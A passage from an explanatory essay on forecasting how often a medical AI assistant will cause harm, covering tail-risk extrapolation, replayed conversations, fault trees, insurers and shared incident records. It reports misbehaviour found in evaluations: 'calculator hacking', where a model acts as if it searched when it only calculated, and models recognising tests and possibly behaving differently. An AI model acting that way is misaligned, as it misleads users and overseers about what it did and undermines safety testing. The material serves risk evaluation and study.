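Some findings should pause the release regardless of how many patients were harmed. If the same mistake harmed three of the five patients, the assistant will probably repeat it until someone corrects it.

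### Extrapolating from tests

Tests can reveal some of these mistakes before any patient is involved, but most tests are too small to show the rarest ones.

A language model can answer the same message differently each time, and Jones and colleagues use this to measure how close it comes to failing on messages it handled correctly. They estimate the chance of a bad reply to each test message and look at the ten messages with the highest chances. If p is the chance of a bad reply to the worst of n messages, they find that roughly

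−log(−log p) = c + d × log n,

where c and d are constants fitted to those ten. This is a straight line, so they extend it to the number of messages expected after release.

Suppose the worst message in 100 produces dangerous advice once in a million replies, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 replies. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of messages. The worst message in 10,000 would then produce dangerous advice about once in 460 replies, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

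Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 messages to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error, but without the method, a test with no failures would provide only an upper limit on the chance of failure.

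The test messages came from the same source as the messages they represented, but real patients' messages would come from a different source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper shows that the forecast is too low whenever the test lacks a rare kind of message that is more dangerous than the others. If one patient in 100,000 describes a heart attack in a way that misleads the assistant, a test of 1,000 messages will probably include no such description, but 10 million uses will include about 100.

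Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two simple experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a product like the assistant.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure rare failures on a single message. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and give each failure less weight the less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 replies from the unsafe version, they can estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

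### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also test a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test.

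The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. The best check is to compare the replay with the simplest outside view, which assumes that each rate will stay as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer on 11 of the 20 rates but no better on average. It was closer on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The new evidence therefore helped most with rates that had changed substantially, and the base rate was hard to beat for the rest.

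The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If a forecast of 30 harms were too low by the same factor, 630 would occur. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they say they have since reduced.

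Models can often recognise a test and may then behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones.

Outsiders can use the method too. Predictions made from a public collection of older chats were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data. The health service could replay written exchanges from its existing advice service, but this would test only the assistant's next reply, not what the patient does afterward.

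### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have long used tree diagrams to trace how a fault leads to an injury. A fault tree starts with the harm, such as a patient with a heart attack staying home on the assistant's advice, and works back through its causes. It joins causes with "or" if any one is enough and with "and" if all must happen together. An event tree starts with the patient's first message and branches forward at each point where something can go right or wrong. The 1975 study of reactor accidents was the first large-scale use of both.

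Suppose the maker adds a second program that checks the assistant's advice and catches nine in ten missed emergencies. With the earlier invented figures for emergencies, missed emergencies and the harm that follows, one path through the event tree then gives

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.0015 = 3 harms,

compared with 30 without the check.

Multiplying 30 by 0.1 is valid only if the check misses a tenth of the emergencies that the assistant misses. The two will tend to miss the same patients if the same language model runs both. If the check missed half of the emergencies that the assistant missed, the forecast would be 15. If the older tools had a similar check, the base rate of 30 already includes its effect, and multiplying by 0.1 would count it twice.

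Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why such trees are harder to build for AI. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators and transformers, but a neural network has no comparable parts. In their method, assessors review a system's abilities, knowledge and access to the world, and trace paths from each to possible harms. They then place each path in a broad band of likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide, and record their assumptions. The wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but a band that wide could include both 3 harms and 30.

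*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two more recent proposals, both mainly about people misusing AI for attacks. In the first, from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts start with an outside view, using historical data to estimate how often an attack succeeds and how much damage it does. Experts then use "key risk indicators", such as a model's scores on hacking tests, to judge how much AI changes each step. Finally, a computer draws random values to show the range of possible losses.

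The second proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can revise the network as test results and incident reports come in, and can include defences as well as attacks. The network can't easily represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a defence, and the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially.

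Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues also say that combining past incidents, test results and expert judgment is an open problem. The officials' calculation was easy because the older tools' records and the limited release both measured serious harms per use, which test scores do not.

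### What each kind of evidence misses

| Evidence | What it can show that past cases can't | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and replayed conversations | How often this model gives a bad reply, including mistakes that no older tool made | What patients do with the advice, and failures too rare for the test |
| Fault and event trees | Harms that have never happened, and how much one safeguard helps | Causes that nobody listed |
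| Limited release | How often the assistant hurts real patients | Harms that appear late or once in several million uses |

Past cases fill some of these gaps. The 12 harms from the older tools include some to patients who misread the advice and some with causes that no analyst would have listed. Reactor accidents show why it helps to use both kinds of evidence, since the 1975 calculation was probably too low and the base rate at the time was too high.

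### How insurers treat AI

Insurers set prices from base rates, and many have refused to cover AI because it lacks one. Until recently, ordinary liability policies covered many losses from AI because they did not mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with hacking, which standard policies also covered by accident until insurers excluded it and sold separate policies.

In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its proposed exclusion for now, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

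In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) suggests that competition may limit their spread, because customers who use AI everywhere will not want a policy that excludes it.

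The insurers' reasons resemble the health service's problem. Lyons points out that they have little loss history, and that one badly adjusted AI system on a production line could turn a single defect into thousands of identical claims. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes the same problem across industries that share a model. A faulty model can fail everywhere at once, whereas a storm damages one region. An executive at the insurer Mosaic, which insures some software that uses AI but not the risks of large language models, called AI's outputs "too much of a black box". AI-related lawsuits are also increasing, with nearly 11 times as many in 2025 as in 2021, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal.

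Other insurers are selling cover for AI risks. In September 2026 Beazley added cover for the cost of voluntarily shutting down an AI system and for regulatory penalties (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). In November Cowbell began selling small and medium-sized businesses a separate policy for harm done by AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Some British insurers now state that their ordinary policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

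The start-up AIUC uses tests in place of the missing base rate. Its auditors try to make a company's AI agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the insurance price depends on the results (Fortune, 2025). Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* objects that nobody has publicly shown that test results predict how often customers file claims or how much they lose. It also notes that an insurer that runs its own tests is not an independent judge of them. AIUC could answer the first objection by publishing its claims data alongside its test results, once it has enough of both.

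An insurer can sensibly refuse a risk with a low average loss if it can't estimate that average, or if all the claims could arrive together, so the exclusions are not evidence that AI does more harm than other products.

### Building the missing reference class

Staged release produces the evidence that insurers and officials lack, because the service knows how many people used the assistant and can follow up on what happened to them. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Utah is doing the same with prescription renewals. But the next country's health service can learn from a limited release only if the first one publishes both the harms and the number of uses, and the new reporting laws don't require the number of uses.

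*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers share incident data, and cites the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists collect and study malpractice claims. That project is a good model for learning how patients come to harm, but a weaker one for estimating how often they do, because the claims don't show how many patients received anaesthesia.

A useful shared record would list, for each release, the number of uses, the serious harms and how the service looked for them, the model version, and whether a person checked the advice. The version matters because rates can change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during that time.

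When the maker replaces the assistant's model, the officials could keep their estimate but halve its weight, as if they had seen 4 harms in 750,000 uses instead of 8 in 1.5 million. The estimated rate would stay at 5.3 per million, but data from the next 500,000 uses would get 40% of the weight in the next estimate instead of 25%.

Shared records would also show how much tools differ in safety, which data from three tools could not. Suppose ten health services each release an assistant to 500,000 uses, with an average of 3 harms per million. Each service would expect about 1.5 harms. The counts would typically vary by 1.2 if all ten assistants were equally safe and by 1.5 if they differed as much as the officials assumed, which is too small a gap to tell the two cases apart. With 5 million uses each, the figures would be 3.9 and 9.5, which are easy to distinguish. The ten services would therefore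 have to keep counting and publishing harms long after their limited releases had ended.
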